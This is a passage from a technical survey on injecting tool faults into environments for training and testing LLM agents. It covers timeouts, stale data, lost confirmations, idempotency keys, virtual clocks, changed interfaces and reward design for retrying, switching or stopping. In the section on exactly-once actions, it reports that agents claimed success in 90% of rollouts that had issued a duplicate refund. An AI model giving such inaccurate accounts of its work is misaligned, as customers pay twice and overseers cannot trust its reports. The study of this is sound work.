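Noticing more faults did not clearly lead to more recoveries. For a given kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also controlled for the model. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Wang and colleagues found reasoning models less robust in most of their settings and observed that they often built elaborate explanations around the noise.

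In the extra experiment, Kraishan told the Claude pair to check after every call whether the result was as expected. Detection of silent faults barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. The experiment tested only one instruction on one model family, so a more specific check might work better.

### Filling in a grid

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) built their list from a grid instead of from observed failures. A perturbation affects one of four targets: the user's message, the written procedures, the context from earlier in the task or the tool descriptions. At each target, information can be missing, redundant or incorrect, which gives twelve families. The grid makes it harder to overlook a category, but it is not evidence that each one is common. One language model chose and wrote the changes, and another checked that the task still had a solution. When information was missing,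 a simulated user supplied it if the agent asked.

The researchers tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with one perturbed version of every task for each family. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 (a relative loss of 21.8%) on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and from 25.0 to 18.4 (26.4%) on Toolathlon, which covers work across software applications. A high clean score did not guarantee robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, but fell to 47.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3.

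Of the perturbations tested, changes to written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, and missing information in the user's message did the most on Toolathlon. A fault list made for one kind of work may therefore omit the most harmful faults in another.

Among changes to tools, false descriptions did the most harm. In tests on one model, Hunyuan-3-High, they lowered success by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. Each group had only about 20 tests, and the tasks differed between groups. The pattern is still plausible, because a false description is the least visible of these changes. A call to the misdescribed tool can succeed without returning an error that would alert the agent.

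Xu and colleagues also read 30 rollouts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after completing the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents notice a fault and recover.

### What the lists leave out

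These lists mostly describe what the agent sees when a call fails, which is not enough to tell whether the call took effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests how agents handle this uncertainty, using six simulated services and a record of every action that took effect. Each task required the agent to perform every action exactly once. In some rollouts, the service carried out the request but its reply was lost. The strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of these cases because they checked before retrying, while weaker models repeated it in 18%.

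Checking did not help when the original request was still on its way, and even the strongest models then repeated the action 56% of the time. Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose a refund request times out and the order still shows no refund. The request may be lost or only delayed, and the two cases look identical until the delayed request arrives. An agent that always completes the refund when the request is lost must eventually send a second request. If the original arrives after that, the customer gets two refunds.

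A better solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. When Li made every service accept such keys, the share of rollouts with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also recommends keys where a service supports them, with checking as a weaker fallback. Agents judged the outcome poorly, reporting success in 90% of the rollouts with a duplicate. A training environment that includes this fault needs a verifier that counts payments, because one that checks only the order's status would miss the second refund.

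Correlated outages, in which several tools fail for a common reason, are also largely absent. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), the injector deliberately keeps tasks from sharing a pattern of faults. *Agent-Reflex* describes an injector that decides separately for each tool result whether to replace it. Iannillo and colleagues do inject bursts, but a burst is not the same as a correlated outage. Suppose a shop's order lookup and its backup each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down only 1% of the time, and switching to the backup usually works. If both depend on the same database and fail only when it does, switching never helps. An agent trained on independent faults would learn to rely on the backup too much.

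Gradual slowdowns get little attention. Iannillo and colleagues inject a fixed delay of 30 seconds, and *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) includes slow tools and late handovers between agents in a benchmark for diagnosing faults. Neither reproduces a service that takes two seconds in the morning and forty by the afternoon. To recognise such a trend, the agent would need to know how long each call took, and a tool's result often does not include that. Only 233 of the 14,829 failures that Iannillo and colleagues found in bug reports were delayed responses, but people may be less likely to report a slow tool than a broken one.

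## How a fault is inserted into a running environment

Every call and every result passes through the injection layer between the agent and its tools. The layer can stop a call, change a result or let both through.

### The path of one call

Iannillo and colleagues built an injection layer for tools that use MCP. To the agent it looks like an ordinary tool server, and to the real server it looks like an ordinary agent. It handles each call in four steps:

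1. It reads the tool's name and arguments.
2. It picks a fault, or none, using a list of probabilities, a record of faults still in force and a random draw.
3. It either answers the agent itself or forwards the call to the real server and then passes on or alters the result.
4. It writes an entry in a log.

The layer can return a made-up error message without calling the tool, but it has to get the real order status from the tool before it can return a slightly wrong one.

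The log matters because a planned fault does not always happen. In 55 of the 450 runs where Iannillo and colleagues had switched injection on, no fault occurred. In at least 17 of those 55, this was because the agent never called a tool. Leaving the 55 runs out raises the measured loss in task completion from 60% to 67%. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each affected call with the type of fault, the rule that triggered it and any delay. For the refund agent, the log should also hold the true result and whether the action ran. The results of later calls are worth keeping too, because *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later call may reveal the truth in time, too late or never. Two rollouts with the same fault and the same outcome can therefore differ in what the agent could have known.

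If the agent's software also contains retry code, the agent sees every fault only when the fault-injection layer sits between the agent and that code. If the layer sits between the retry code and the tools, the retry code can hide some faults and make others worse. When Li added automatic retries that the model could not see, the share of rollouts in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the retry code repeated actions that had already taken effect.

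### Bench2Robust's algorithm

The injection layer that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues built for *Bench2Robust* can block chosen tools for a whole rollout, which forces the agent to find another route or give up. It handles every other call as follows:

1. If the rollout has already had five injected faults, or the last two calls to this tool both had one, the tool runs normally.
2. Otherwise, the layer draws one of the ten outcomes in the table below.
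3. For an explicit fault, the layer returns an error message and does not run the tool, so the database stays as it was.
4. For a silent fault, the layer runs the tool and changes only what the agent reads.

| Outcome | Probability | Does the tool run? | What the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 60% | Yes | The true result |
| Timeout | 6% | No | "Error: request timed out after 30s" |
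| Rate limit | 5% | No | Too many requests |
| Server error | 5% | No | Internal server error |
| Malformed response | 4% | No | Garbled text |
| Authentication error | 3% | No | Access forbidden |
| Changed schema | 3% | No | Unknown or missing field |
| Partial data | 5% | Yes | Important fields are empty |
| Stale value | 4% | Yes | An earlier status |
| Factual error | 5% | Yes | A value changed by 10% to 25% |

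Explicit faults add up to 26% and silent ones to 14%. A refund that needs only three calls therefore has a 0.6³ ≈ 22% chance of meeting no fault. One possible rollout of the refund task looks like this:

| Call | Outcome | In the shop | What the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the customer | No fault | The search runs | The customer's record |
| Look up the order | Timeout | Nothing happens | A timeout error |
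| Look it up again | Stale value | The lookup finds a delivered order | "Pending" |
| Look it up a third time | No draw, after two faults in a row | The lookup runs | "Delivered" |
| Issue the refund | Server error | Nothing happens | A server error |
| Issue it again | No fault | The status becomes "return requested" | A confirmation |

The agent makes the third lookup only if it doubts the result of the second, for example because the customer insists that the bottle has arrived. An agent that believes the "pending" result refuses the refund and fails the task.

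Because of the limit of two faults in a row, a tool always runs by the third consecutive attempt unless the layer has blocked it. Three errors in a row therefore mean that the tool will not work for the rest of the rollout. An agent could learn this rule, but real outages do not follow it. A service that is down for five minutes will fail three quick calls and work later, and the algorithm has no fault of that length. Loosening or tightening the limit barely changed the difficulty, with the untrained model's pass rate staying between 21.6% and 23.9% across the three settings that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tried.

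The algorithm allows each tool to have its own fault probabilities, but the published configuration gives only one set, so a fault is as likely on a lookup as on a refund.

### When the action and the message disagree

In Bench2Robust, an error message always means that the action did not happen. But a real payment service can complete a refund even when the agent receives a timeout error. If the service treats every request as a new payment, a retry then refunds the customer twice.

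An injection layer therefore has to record separately whether the action is committed, meaning that it has taken effect, and what the agent was told. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, test decisions after a timeout in three situations that look identical to the agent. In refund terms, each choice leads to the following number of payments:

| Agent's choice | First request never ran | Still running | Already committed |
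|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry without that key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let W be the set of situations that fit everything the agent has seen. Liu and colleagues count a retry as justified if

the original key protects it, or for every w in W, the first request has ended and had no effect.

This rule applies to the decision, whatever its result, so a blind retry breaks the rule even if it happens to work. In training, a reward based on the final database would instead reinforce that retry.

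Like a timeout, a server error can leave it unclear whether an action went through. The payments company Stripe, in its guide *Advanced error handling*, tells developers to treat the outcome of a request that returns error 500 as unknown. When an action had gone through but the service returned a 500, the six strongest models that Li tested repeated the action in 8% of rollouts and two weaker models in 47%, well above their rates after a timeout. Training in an environment where a 500 always means that nothing happened would probably strengthen the habit of repeating actions.

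Some actions are safe to repeat anyway. Li's billing service rejects a second full refund of the same charge, and the test shop would reject a second return because the order no longer counts as delivered. Charges, emails and social media posts usually have no such protection. An environment meant to teach caution about retries needs unprotected actions like these, because otherwise the agent can retry carelessly without consequences.

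### Idempotency keys and checks before a retry

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by resending the request until a confirmation arrives. Performing it exactly once is harder and needs support from the service, such as an idempotency key.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes one version, in which the client attaches a unique key to the first request. Once the operation begins, Stripe saves the result under that key, and a repeat with the same key gets the saved result instead of a second payment. If the repeat asks for a different amount, Stripe returns an error. Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, so a later retry could start a new payment.

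The key protects the customer only if the agent sends it with the first request and reuses it for the retry. When Li offered keys on every action that needed one and delayed the original request, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. Duplicates did result from 68% of the 56 retries whose first request had no key. The agent made up a new key for two other retries, and both caused duplicates.

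Software around the agent can create the keys instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. The interval is a weak point because a retry just after it ends would get a new key, while two identical payments that the customer intends could get the same key.

If a service has no keys, checking before a retry works better the sooner evidence of the first attempt appears. In Li's experiments, agents that checked before retrying after a lost confirmation created duplicates in 13.4% of cases when the records lagged, and in 0.8% when they were up to date. Across several kinds of fault, the strongest models duplicated fewer actions when they had no records to check (13%) than when the records lagged (31%). Without records, they usually asked a human operator.

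### Simulating a lost confirmation

Bench2Robust's algorithm could simulate lost confirmations with a small change. On some timeouts, the layer would run the tool, withhold the result and return the usual error. Making the simulation useful would take more work, and Li's benchmark has most of the parts needed.

- The error text and the time that passes must be the same whether or not the action ran, or the agent could learn to tell the cases apart from clues that real services do not give.
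- A ledger records every committed action, including ones that the agent later reverses. A customer whom the shop charged twice and then repaid was still charged twice.
- A queue holds delayed requests and commits them later, whatever the agent has done in the meantime.
- The services need realistic records and, for some actions, idempotency keys. Without them, the agent has no good way to recover.

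Li attaches each fault to a particular action, such as the first email to a given customer. If the agent's request is invalid, the service returns its real error, and the fault occurs on the next valid attempt instead.

Li also tested whether agents could tell from the simulation if an action had committed. In matched pairs of rollouts that differed only in whether it had, the agent's first step after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs. Repeated runs of an identical rollout agreed in 82%, so the agents evidently could not tell the two situations apart.

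### Templates, rules and written faults

The layer also needs text or data to put in place of the true result. The simplest source is a fixed template, which is exactly repeatable and suits timeouts and status codes because they look much the same from one service to another. However, the agent may learn to recognize the template's wording rather than the kind of fault it represents.

Some faults are inserted by applying rules to the real result a tool returns. Bench2Robust empties fields, restores earlier statuses and changes values by 10% to 25%. The layer that Iannillo and colleagues built replaces random characters, swaps words or changes a value's type, such as from text to a number. These rules are repeatable and work with almost any tool, but they don't account for what the data mean. If a rule raises an order's total without changing the item prices, the total no longer matches their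 sum. Checking the sum is sensible, but an agent that relies on that check will miss a stale record in which every figure agrees.

A language model can make such changes consistently. Chen, Cai and colleagues use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, to rewrite some tool results as failures, cut-off outputs, misleading answers or answers full of irrelevant detail. This gives more variety than a template, but a model can also write errors that no real service would return. The same Qwen model plays the simulated user, so the agent sees the same writing patterns in the user's messages and the altered tool results. The researchers compare training with and without this noise, but they do not compare model-written noise with noise from templates or rules, so their results do not show whether using a model is worth the extra effort.

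Their method may also produce lost confirmations by accident. The formula for tool noise takes the true result as its input, which implies that the tool has already run. If the tool also runs before a failure is injected, a refund can be recorded in the database while the agent reads an error. The description of the method does not cover how the environment handles this case.

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to simulate the tools themselves, which makes it possible to imitate many services without building them. However, unless a database keeps track of what happened, the simulation may contradict itself, for example by reporting that a refund was issued and later showing no record of it.

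| Source of the fault | Realism | Repeatability | What an agent might learn to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Good for standard errors, poor for wrong data | Exact | The exact wording |
| Rule | Uses real data but can create contradictions | Exact with the same random seed | Typical traces of the rule |
| Language model | Varied and usually coherent, but sometimes implausible | Exact only if developers store the text | The model's style |

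The wording of an environment can change an agent's decision even when the facts stay the same. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the correct idempotency key and an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the correct one in 10 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna did so in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The experiment tested prompts rather than training, but it suggests that using a single fixed wording for each fault is risky.

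A sensible compromise is to collect many real error messages, have a model write more variants before training starts, and store them all. The layer can then pick one using a random seed. Testing the agent on wordings and writers kept out of training would show whether it has learned the style of the training messages.

### Delay without waiting

The injection layer of Iannillo and colleagues makes the agent wait in real time. A delayed response takes 30 extra seconds, and a missing response leaves the agent hanging, with a limit of 3,000 seconds per task. This is realistic and works with real tools, but it would slow down training. One 30-second wait in each of the 45,000 rollouts that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues scheduled would add 375 hours of waiting, though many rollouts can wait at the same time. Bench2Robust avoids this delay by reporting a 30-second timeout without actually waiting.

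A virtual clock, a number that the environment increases after each call, lets time pass in the shop without making anyone wait. Suppose the agent requests a refund at second 0. The layer schedules the payment for second 90, moves the clock to 30 and returns a timeout. The agent checks the payments and finds none. If it retries at once, the customer receives one refund immediately and another from the first request at second 90. If it instead calls a tool that waits for two minutes, the clock jumps to 150, the environment commits the payment scheduled for second 90, and the agent finds it on the next check.

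Li used such a clock to test how much waiting helps. When the delay was always 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking completed the payment, post or other action exactly once in 99% of rollouts. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour raised the figure only to 84%, at an average of 50 simulated minutes per rollout.

A virtual clock works only if every service in the environment uses it, which rules out most real tools. The designer also has to decide how far the clock advances while the agent thinks. If it doesn't advance, a model that reasons for a minute before each call will encounter more changes between calls in deployment than it did in training. The agent needs some way to read the time, such as timestamps in the results, or it cannot learn that waiting helped.

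### Making a fault repeatable

A random seed makes faults more or less repeatable depending on how the layer uses it. If the layer takes its random numbers from one long sequence, a single extra call changes every later fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* computes a separate seed for each possible fault from details such as the task, trial, step number and recovery attempt, so an extra draw at one step leaves the seeds of later steps unchanged. An extra call still shifts the step numbers, though. Li avoids this problem by tying each fault to a particular action.

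The rest of a rollout can vary even when the injected faults are the same. Iannillo and colleagues use seeds but cannot reproduce their runs exactly, because the agent's model does not always give the same output for the same input.

Developers can reduce this variation by starting from a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment at one moment. For the refund agent, they could save the shop just before the refund call and run the next step many times, half with a timeout before the payment and half with one after it. The snapshot has to include the database, the agent's history, the clock, the queue of delayed requests, the stored idempotency keys, the fault counts and the state of the random number generator. If it leaves out the queue, for example, a delayed refund disappears when the developers restore the shop.

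Real tools rarely allow snapshots, but developers can record their results. *AgentCheck* describes a program that runs an agent with its real tools and saves every result. It then runs the agent again with one result altered. During this second run, it uses the recording to answer matching calls and contacts the real tools only once the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. Developers can then test a fix against the same fault. For the weakest agent tested, adding retries raised the success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%, but the agent still failed in more than half of cases when given stale data, with every fix tried. Recordings are less useful for training, because a learning agent keeps making calls that haven't been recorded.

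## Training with changed interfaces and noisy observations

An injection layer can also change the environment without breaking any tool. It can rename the shop's refund tool, or make the order lookup return the status in the middle of a page of adverts. The agent can still complete the task if it reads the current tool descriptions and outputs instead of repeating a call from training. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a simulated household, where the call for moving to a drawer changes from `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` to `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`.

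### Keeping the scorer in step

| Change | What the agent should learn | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed tool or parameter | Take names from the current documentation | The new names, if it compares calls |
| Reordered tools | Choose by description, not position | No change |
| Extra tools | Compare descriptions before choosing | A check that no extra tool also does the job |
| New rule in a tool's description | Apply the current rule | A recalculated answer |
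| New result format or irrelevant text | Find the value that matters | No change |
| Changed page layout | Find a button by its label | The button's new position |

A verifier that checks a shop's final database can stay the same when a tool is renamed, because the injection layer can translate the new call into the old one before running it. But many training sets have no working database, so the verifier compares the agent's call with a stored correct call instead. If the stored call keeps the old name, training penalizes the agent for using the new name given in the documentation.

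In *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) start from simple examples with one tool, a correct call and a correct answer. They then add similar but unhelpful tools, make the request less direct, or bury the tool's result in system logs. These changes deliberately leave the correct call and answer intact, so a program can still score the rollout by exact comparison. When they replace the result with an error, the original answer no longer applies, so a language model judges the response instead.

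After this training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 56.5% to 59.9% on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and from 53.0% to 59.3% on ACEBench, another test of tool use. These gains are relative to the model before training, so they include any improvement that reinforcement learning on unperturbed examples would have produced. On the leaderboard, the model got much better at recognising that no tool fitted a request (69.3% to 81.2%) but worse at recognising that one did (83.3% to 72.2%). Its score on multi-turn tasks fell from 15.6% to 14.9%. The training examples are short, so they offer little practice at long tasks.

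Other developers routinely give the agent more tools than a task needs. In the training described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the agent sees an average of 61.9 tools per task, from a total of 1,107.

### When the documentation is out of date

In *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced ToolEVO, a method for training agents to use tools that change. They used GPT-4 to create two new versions of a set of question-answering tools, with altered names, parameters and response formats. The agent's prompt always describes the original tools, but during training the environment runs one of the new versions. A call to a tool that no longer exists returns an error message with the recommended replacement.

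The agent explores this environment by tree search, trying several next calls from the same point and following the promising ones. The researchers fine-tune the model on its successful attempts. For comparison, they train a second model on attempts collected in the same way with the original tools. The table gives average success rates on the easier questions.

| Model | Training | Original tools | Changed tools used in ToolEVO training | Changed tools kept for testing |
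|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 35.5% | 31.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original tools | 70.2% | 37.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Changed tools | 66.7% | 66.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | None | 48.2% | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | Original tools | 68.8% | 40.8% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | Changed tools | 70.7% | 68.7% | 65.3% |

Training on the original tools gave both models, Llama and Qwen, a large gain, but most of it disappeared when the tools changed. Training on changed tools preserved nearly all of the gain, even on the version reserved for testing. It lowered Llama's score on the original tools by 3.5 points and raised Qwen's by 1.9. On the harder questions, both models did slightly better with the original tools after training on changed ones.

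The test is easier than many real interface changes. GPT-4 made both sets of changes, and the error message names the new tool to use. The agent mainly learns to act on that message, since the documentation in its prompt is wrong. Removing the step in which Llama reflects on failed calls cut its success on the reserved tools from 61.6% to 41.7%. A real service may return only "not found", without naming a replacement tool.

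### When the documentation is current

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* tests the other case, in which the prompt describes the changed tools correctly. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools. They trained one version to imitate correct examples and another by reinforcement learning, and kept the tools the same throughout both. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged across tests where the researchers changed several tools separately.

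| Change at test time | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| New keyword for a call's arguments | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Results in a less structured format | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| Synonyms for tool names | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Random tool names | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Familiar tool name with a new meaning | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| New discount rule | 72.7% | 92.4% |
| Reversed dependencies between tools | 39.7% | 43.6% |
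| Irrelevant text in the request | 75.2% | 61.0% |

Changes of format did almost no harm, so there is little reason to train on them, at least for this model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found that response formats mattered much less than names and parameters. The most harmful changes contradict something the model learned. For example, in the test with a familiar name, the old distance tool's description limits it to one fixed pair of cities, and a new tool does the general calculation.

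A model that sees the new documentation does not always apply it correctly. In one example, the imitation-trained model correctly noted that a discounted price was now 0.1 times the original, but then calculated 18.8 / 0.1 as 94 instead of 188. Dividing by 0.2, the factor used for children's tickets in training, would have given 94.

The model trained with reinforcement learning handled changed tools better, although its training environment never varied them. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for wrong calls, which pushes the model to read descriptions. Another possible reason is that the learning rate was 30 times smaller, which may have changed the original model less. The advantage also shrank in relative terms with more training. When familiar names had new meanings, the model kept, depending on the tool, 82% to 93% of its clean accuracy after 40 training steps but only 70%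 to 80% after 280.

To make imitation more robust, the researchers perturbed 30% of the examples in three ways. Some had rewritten tool names and documentation, some had unexpected feedback followed by a correction, and some had fatal errors followed by a refusal to answer. In the hardest test with a familiar name, accuracy was 50% below the clean baseline without these examples and 4% below it with all three kinds.

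Each kind of training example helped mainly on the matching test. Training only on examples with rewritten names reduced the accuracy loss on the renaming test to 15%, but accuracy was still 34% below the baseline when a tool's error message named a replacement. Training only on examples with unexpected feedback reduced the loss on the error-message test to 3% but left the loss on the renaming test at 30%. A training environment that only renames things is therefore a poor substitute for one that also injects faults.

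The study uses one small model and a narrow set of tasks, but the main patterns held when the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both versions.

### Irrelevant details in what the agent reads

One result in the table above is unfavorable to reinforcement learning. Wrapping a short question in polite chatter lowered the score of the model trained that way by 30 points, compared with 7 for the model trained by imitation. A model that has only seen tidy requests gets no practice at ignoring irrelevant text, so adding clutter during training might help.

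Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested this with clutter in the observations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in one text environment at a time and measured its success in the others. The environments were WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). Training in one usually made the model worse in the others. Training in ALFWorld, for example, lowered its success rate in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%.

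The researchers examined two properties of the training environment that might explain how much ability the model kept. One was the amount of information in each observation, measured in characters. The other was planning complexity, measured by the average number of steps in a rollout, with failed rollouts counted as the maximum of 50 steps. They ranked the trained models in each unfamiliar environment and added up each model's ranks, so a lower total means better transfer.

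| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per rollout | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two environments that score fairly high on both properties transferred best. Realism did not explain the ranking, since an abstract puzzle transferred better than a simulated household. But four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and ALFWorld's rollouts are only 1.5 steps shorter than SciWorld's. Liu, Guan and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

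Their experiment with added detail is more informative. In ALFWorld, they inserted sentences about objects irrelevant to the task, such as a dusty mug. They added adverts and unsuitable products to WebShop, and in Sokoban they placed objects outside the walls, where the player could never reach them. The underlying games and their rewards stayed the same, so the scorer needed no adjustment.

The experiment used two starting models. Both had received a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and one had also been trained to imitate examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The averages below are calculated from the published success rates and cover only the environments that each model did not train in during the experiment. They also leave out SciWorld for the model without imitation training, which almost never succeeded there.

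| Starting model | Training environment | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without imitation | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| Without imitation | WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Without imitation | Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| With imitation | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| With imitation | WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
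| With imitation | Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Added detail raised the average in all six cases, by a relative 6% to 33%. For the model without imitation, the paper reports gains of 33% to 43%, but its own formula and success rates give 20% to 30%. In every case the model still ended up below where it started, so the added detail reduced the damage from narrow training but produced no new ability. For the model without imitation, adding detail also lowered success in Sokoban by two or three points.

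Scores in the training environment changed by anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 4. The researchers had to tune the amount of clutter, because too little had no visible effect and too much made the tasks hard to learn. For the model trained with imitation, they added clutter to only half of the rollouts.

The result supports the idea that practice at ignoring irrelevant text helps, since the added sentences were all useless. Liu, Guan and colleagues take it as causal support for their broader idea that rich observations help, but an environment with more *useful* information might have a different effect. Step-by-step reasoning also mattered, in some cases far more than the added text. When the model with imitation trained in ALFWorld without reasoning before each action, its success rate in WebShop was 1.0%, compared with 30.5% when it trained with reasoning.

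### Many call formats and agent frameworks

Customers run the same model in different agent frameworks (also called harnesses or scaffolds), the programs that give the model its instructions and tools and return the tools' results to it. Switching frameworks changes tool names, call formats and instructions all at once.

In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2026) collected training rollouts for a coding model from six frameworks, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and Claude Code. More training on rollouts from one framework steadily improved results in that framework, but the skill transferred poorly to others. Training on OpenHands rollouts helped little in SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent rollouts helped moderately in OpenHands. These results are a good argument for including several frameworks in training.

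Developers disagree about how far to take the variation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training with nine combinations of three ways to present tools and three ways to call them, so that the model learns what a tool means instead of one syntax. *ACLArena* (2026) instead converts every dataset to a single format, on the grounds that several syntaxes for the same operation split the training signal. A developer who controls the deployed format has less to gain from variety. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model trains on imitation data from several frameworks, then does reinforcement learning only in the one that customers use.

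Generating many formats can also introduce mistakes. With K2-Horizon, a bug in how tools were presented led the model to supply `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`. Fixing the bug raised single-turn accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard from 74.65% to 76.98%. During training, a bug like this would penalise the agent for following the documentation it was given.

It is harder to show that variety itself produces robustness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one model performed well across several frameworks and calls this consistent with its varied training data, but it does not compare that model with one trained without the variety. The training method may matter as much as variety. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), models trained in a single framework also worked in others. In one unfamiliar framework, a 30-billion-parameter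 model trained by imitation produced valid submissions 17.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for one trained by reinforcement learning. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a cleaner design, which varies parts of the framework separately and keeps some combinations out of training.

### Changed screens

Agents that operate a screen can memorise where a button is or what it looks like. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) distinguishes the two with simulated screens that change one thing at a time: the icons, their names, their positions or the amount of clutter. If an agent fails only when the icons move, it has probably memorised their positions.

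Real web pages are harder to vary because their owners control them. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) instead saves pages, edits their underlying structure and redisplays them, much as robotics researchers change the textures and lighting in a simulator. The edited pages exposed systematic weaknesses in models that locate items on a screen, and the researchers also used such pages as training data. The scorer has to read each button's position from the edited page, or it will reward clicks on the empty space where a button used to be.

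## Rewarding the agent for retrying, switching or stopping

A verifier that checks the right database can still reward a bad decision, because luck partly determines how a perturbed rollout ends. Suppose the refund agent's order lookup times out. In one rollout, the agent blindly repeats the call, the fault has cleared by chance, and the refund earns full reward. In another, the agent tries again but the lookup is still down, so it looks for a substitute, finds none and hands the customer to a human. This is sensible, but the reward is zero because the database shows no refund.

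Random faults can also make retrying look more effective than it is. Because Bench2Robust's random faults always clear by the third attempt, an agent trained only on them would never need to switch tools or stop. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues therefore decide in advance whether each rollout will require retrying, switching or stopping.

### Three scenarios

The injection layer assigns each rollout one of three scenarios and enforces it by blocking tools for the whole rollout. Random faults still affect the unblocked tools.

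| Scenario | What the layer blocks | Right response | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original route viable | Nothing | Retry | The order lookup times out once, then works |
| Switch required | One of several equivalent routes | Use another route | The order lookup is down, but a tool that lists all the customer's orders works |
| No route left | Every route that could complete the task | Stop and hand over to a human | The refund tool is down |

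The second scenario needs tools that overlap, so Chen, Nguyen and colleagues added five to the shop's original 16. The new tools only retrieve information, so the refund tool has no substitute. The overlap is also inexact. The list of orders contains only summaries, so an agent that switches to it has to check that no details it needs are missing.

### Scoring a rollout

The reward for a completed task is

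R = eff × rep,

and for any other rollout it is

R = 0.3 × (matched actions / required actions) × rep.

- The efficiency term is eff = max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 12)), where n is the number of turns. The first 12 turns are free and each later one costs 0.02.
- The repetition term, rep, is normally 1. It falls to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it makes the call four times or more.
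- The fraction in the second formula gives partial credit for the required actions that the agent performed. Without it, 38% of the training tasks would give every rollout the same reward, leaving nothing to compare.

Suppose that the refund task requires three actions (find the customer, look up the order and issue the refund) and that a blocked call does not count as a match.

| Rollout | Turns | Calculation | Reward |
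|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup times out, and the agent retries and issues the refund | 10 | 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| The layer blocks the lookup, and the agent switches to the list of orders and issues the refund | 16 | 0.92 × 1 | 0.92 |
| The layer blocks the refund tool, and the agent tries it twice and hands over to a human | 9 | 0.3 × 2/3 × 1 | 0.20 |

The efficiency term is mild. Rollouts end after 25 steps, so if each step counts as one turn, the term never falls below 0.74. A completed task with three identical calls then earns at least 0.37, more than any failed task can. A fourth identical call reduces the reward to zero, even if the customer gets the refund.

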